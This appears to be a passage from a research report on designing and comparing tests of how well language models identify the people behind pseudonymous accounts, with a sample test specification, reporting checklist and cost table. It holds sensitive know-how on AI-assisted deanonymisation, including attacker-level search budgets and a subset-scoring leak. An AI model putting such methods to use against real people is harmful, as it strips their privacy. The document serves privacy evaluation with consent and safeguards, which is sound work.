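Results in different rows sometimes become comparable after an adjustment. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues found about 55% of the LinkedIn users and 67% of the Reddit users whose histories they had split by time. But the LinkedIn test had nine times as many candidates. When the researchers cut that pool to 10,000, they found 63% of the LinkedIn users, and the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to four. Both tests then had the same number of candidates, the same precision and a match for every target.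 The texts, the people and the models still differed, and any of these could explain the remaining gap.

The 19-point gap between the agent's 67% on Hacker News and the best model's 48% in Wen and Li's test doesn't show which system is better. Both systems searched the live web for a name and could abstain, but the agent read a summary of a user's posts, while the other model read one invented interview. The people differed too. Comparing either figure with Ko and colleagues' results on tables of ten people would be an even worse mistake.

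Even tests on the same texts can be hard to combine. Three teams tried to identify the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. Ko and colleagues confirmed six matches, the same number as Li, but they can't tell whether these are the same people, because neither team disclosed the identities. If all these matches and Lermen and colleagues' nine are right, the three teams together identified between 9 and 21 of the 125 scientists, or 7% to 17%. The teams could narrow this range without exchanging names. Each could send a trusted third party the numbers of the transcripts it had matched, and the third party could publish only how many the lists had in common.

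### Linking tests without sharing the data

Teams can make separate tests easier to compare by all running the same *reference model*, in the same simple set-up, on their own targets. Suppose the reference model identifies 20% of the targets in test A and 40% in test B, while model X scores 50% in test A and model Y scores 60% in test B. Y has the higher score, but its targets were probably easier.

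A rough correction compares each model's odds (successes divided by failures) with the reference model's odds in the same test. X's odds are 1, four times the reference model's 0.25. Y's odds are 1.5, only 2.25 times the reference model's 0.67. This suggests that X is the stronger model, provided that the targets in test B are easier for every model to the same degree. That may not be true if one model was trained on much more Reddit text than another. Using several reference models would help reveal this problem, because their ranking would change from one test to the other.

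The published studies don't allow even this correction, because no two teams are known to have used the same model in the same role. The closest comparison is between two versions of DeepSeek Flash. Without search, V4 named at least 15% of Wen and Li's interviewees, while V4.1 named 5% of Desai and colleagues' reviewers. The reviewers may have been harder to identify, but the change of version or the second team's lower effort setting could also explain the gap.

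An open-weight model would make the best reference, because no company can change or withdraw a copy that testers have saved. Testers can also run it on their own computers without sending confidential texts to anyone. The model would slowly go out of date, so before replacing it, testers should run the old and new models side by side for a while.

Teams could also share targets through a hosted test. Wen and Li say that theirs will include safeguards to stop models' answers from disclosing identities. A team that runs a model on its own server would still receive every interview the host sent to it, so the host should run open-weight models itself and use its own account for commercial ones, choosing providers that don't keep the text. The host should also refuse to score subsets chosen by a team. Otherwise the team could submit the full set, then the same set without one person, and work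 out from the two totals whether the model had identified that person.

A fixed set of invented people is the easiest to share, and researchers can rerun it whenever a new model appears. But models can learn the answers once they are online, and the test may become too easy. Claude 4.5 already matched the person in 59 of 60 cases when Ko and colleagues specified whom to find, so a better model could hardly score higher. Testers can check for learned answers by making new tables with the same recipe and comparing scores on the old and new ones. Ko and colleagues' recipe produces a pair of tables that share five attributes, three of them broad and two rare enough to single someone out. Adding people who closely resemble the target would make the test harder.

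Full reporting costs almost nothing and works for every kind of test. A report should state:

- the task, who the targets were and what text the model read
- where the answers came from and what the testers removed from the text
- the exact model, the date and the effort setting
- the search service, the blocked sites, and the number of searches allowed and made
- the prompt or, if the testers withhold it, how long they worked on it and whose data they used
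- whether the model could abstain and how many names it could give
- the number of candidates and the share of targets that had a match
- how many targets the testers dropped, and why
- the rule for deciding whether a name was right
- what the ethics board approved, whom the testers warned and what an outsider can check.

Dropped targets are easy to overlook. In the test on histories split by time, Lermen and colleagues removed 83 users because a model refused to summarise their comments, and two more because they had no useful comments left. Since the paper gives these numbers, readers can work out that counting all 85 as failures would have lowered the 67% result by only about one point, even if all of them had been among the 5,000 targets.

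The report should also give five counts. For targets who could be found, it should count right names, wrong names and answers with no name. For targets who couldn't be found, it should count answers with a name and answers without one. Readers can then calculate recall, precision and the other rates in whichever form another study used.

### A complete specification

The invented test below measures how often two models can name the person behind a pseudonymous account.

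| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 adult volunteers who have never publicly linked their pseudonymous account to their name | They resemble the people at risk more closely than users who name themselves do. |
| People with no match | 340 of the 800 have no public page under their own name that fits their posts | They show how often a model names a stranger when nobody can be found. |
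| Tuning group | 100 people, of whom 60 can be found | Developers need people to practise on who don't count towards the result. |
| Test group | 700 people, of whom 400 can be found | With 400 findable people, recall has a margin of error of about five points. |
| Text | Each person's latest 100 comments, without names, usernames or personal websites | Every model gets the same evidence, and none can succeed by looking up a leftover identifier. |
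| Small budget | One plain prompt, default effort, no tools | This shows whom the model can recognise from memory. |
| Medium budget | The same prompt and effort, with up to 10 searches | This resembles what a curious person with a chatbot could do. |
| Large budget | Highest effort, up to 50 searches and 40 hours of development for each model | This comes closer to a determined attacker, and both models get equal help. |
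| Search | One shared service, with the forum itself blocked | Otherwise a model could read more of the account than the 100 comments. |
| Comparisons | An open-weight reference model at the small and medium budgets, and a simple search program with no language model | These show how hard the targets are and how much a language model adds. |
| Repeats | Five runs on 100 people at the medium budget | These show how much the score varies by chance. |
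| Answers | One name with a confidence rating, "I could not find this person" or "I decline" | This separates failures from refusals and gives no credit for a long list of guesses. |
| Refusals | Count as failures in the main result, with a second figure that assumes they would all have succeeded | The two figures show what users get today and the most that refusals could be hiding. |
| Scoring | Choose a confidence cut-off that gives 90% precision in the tuning group, then apply it unchanged to the test group | An attacker also has to choose a cut-off before knowing the answers. |
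| Logging | Keep all queries, results and answers for one year | An auditor can check for leaks, and deletion then limits the risk to participants. |

A third party, such as a university office with no part in the research, should hold the participants' names and decide which of them can be found before any model runs. For the test group, the software should send each answer straight to this office, which marks it and returns only the totals, so the researchers never learn who the participants are. This can't work for the tuning group, because developers have to study individual failures to improve their system. Those 100 people would need a separate consent form saying that the developers may learn their names.

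All participants must also agree to let the testers send their comments to model companies and a search service. In return, the office could tell them privately whether a model had identified them and which details had revealed their identity.

The team should publish the specification before it runs the test, so that nobody can choose a more flattering denominator afterwards. It can also publish the plain prompt but withhold the software built for the large budget.

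Suppose one model, at the large budget, names 180 of the 400 findable people correctly and 12 incorrectly, and also names somebody for 3 of the 300 who can't be found. Its recall is 45%, and its precision in the test is 92% (180 ÷ 195). With the same error rates, precision would be about 79% if only one target in ten could be found, and about 31% if only one in a hundred could. Three errors in 300 are also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, which would lower the 79% to about 61%. The report should give these figures next to the 92%, because the precision for ordinary accounts may be closer to one of them.

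The table below estimates the cost. It assumes $1 for a medium run and $4 for a large one, the two ends of Lermen and colleagues' range for their agent, and 3 cents for a run without tools, similar to what Desai and colleagues paid to have a model judge one text. The wages and payments are also assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to participants | 800 × $50 | $40,000 |
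| Checking who can be found | 800 × 20 minutes at $50 an hour | $13,300 |
| Developers | 2 models × 40 hours × $100 | $8,000 |
| Tuning runs | 2 models × 5 versions × 100 people × $4 | $4,000 |
| Test runs | 2 models × 700 people × $5.03 | $7,000 |
| Repeat runs | 2 models × 100 people × 4 extra runs × $1 | $800 |
| Reference model | 700 people × $1.03 | $700 |
| Marking names | 40 hours × $50 | $2,000 |
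| **Total** | | **About $76,000** |

Running the models is only about a sixth of the total cost, so testing a third model would be fairly cheap once the participants had signed up. Halving the number of participants would save about $27,000 in payments and checks but widen the margin of error on recall from five points to seven.
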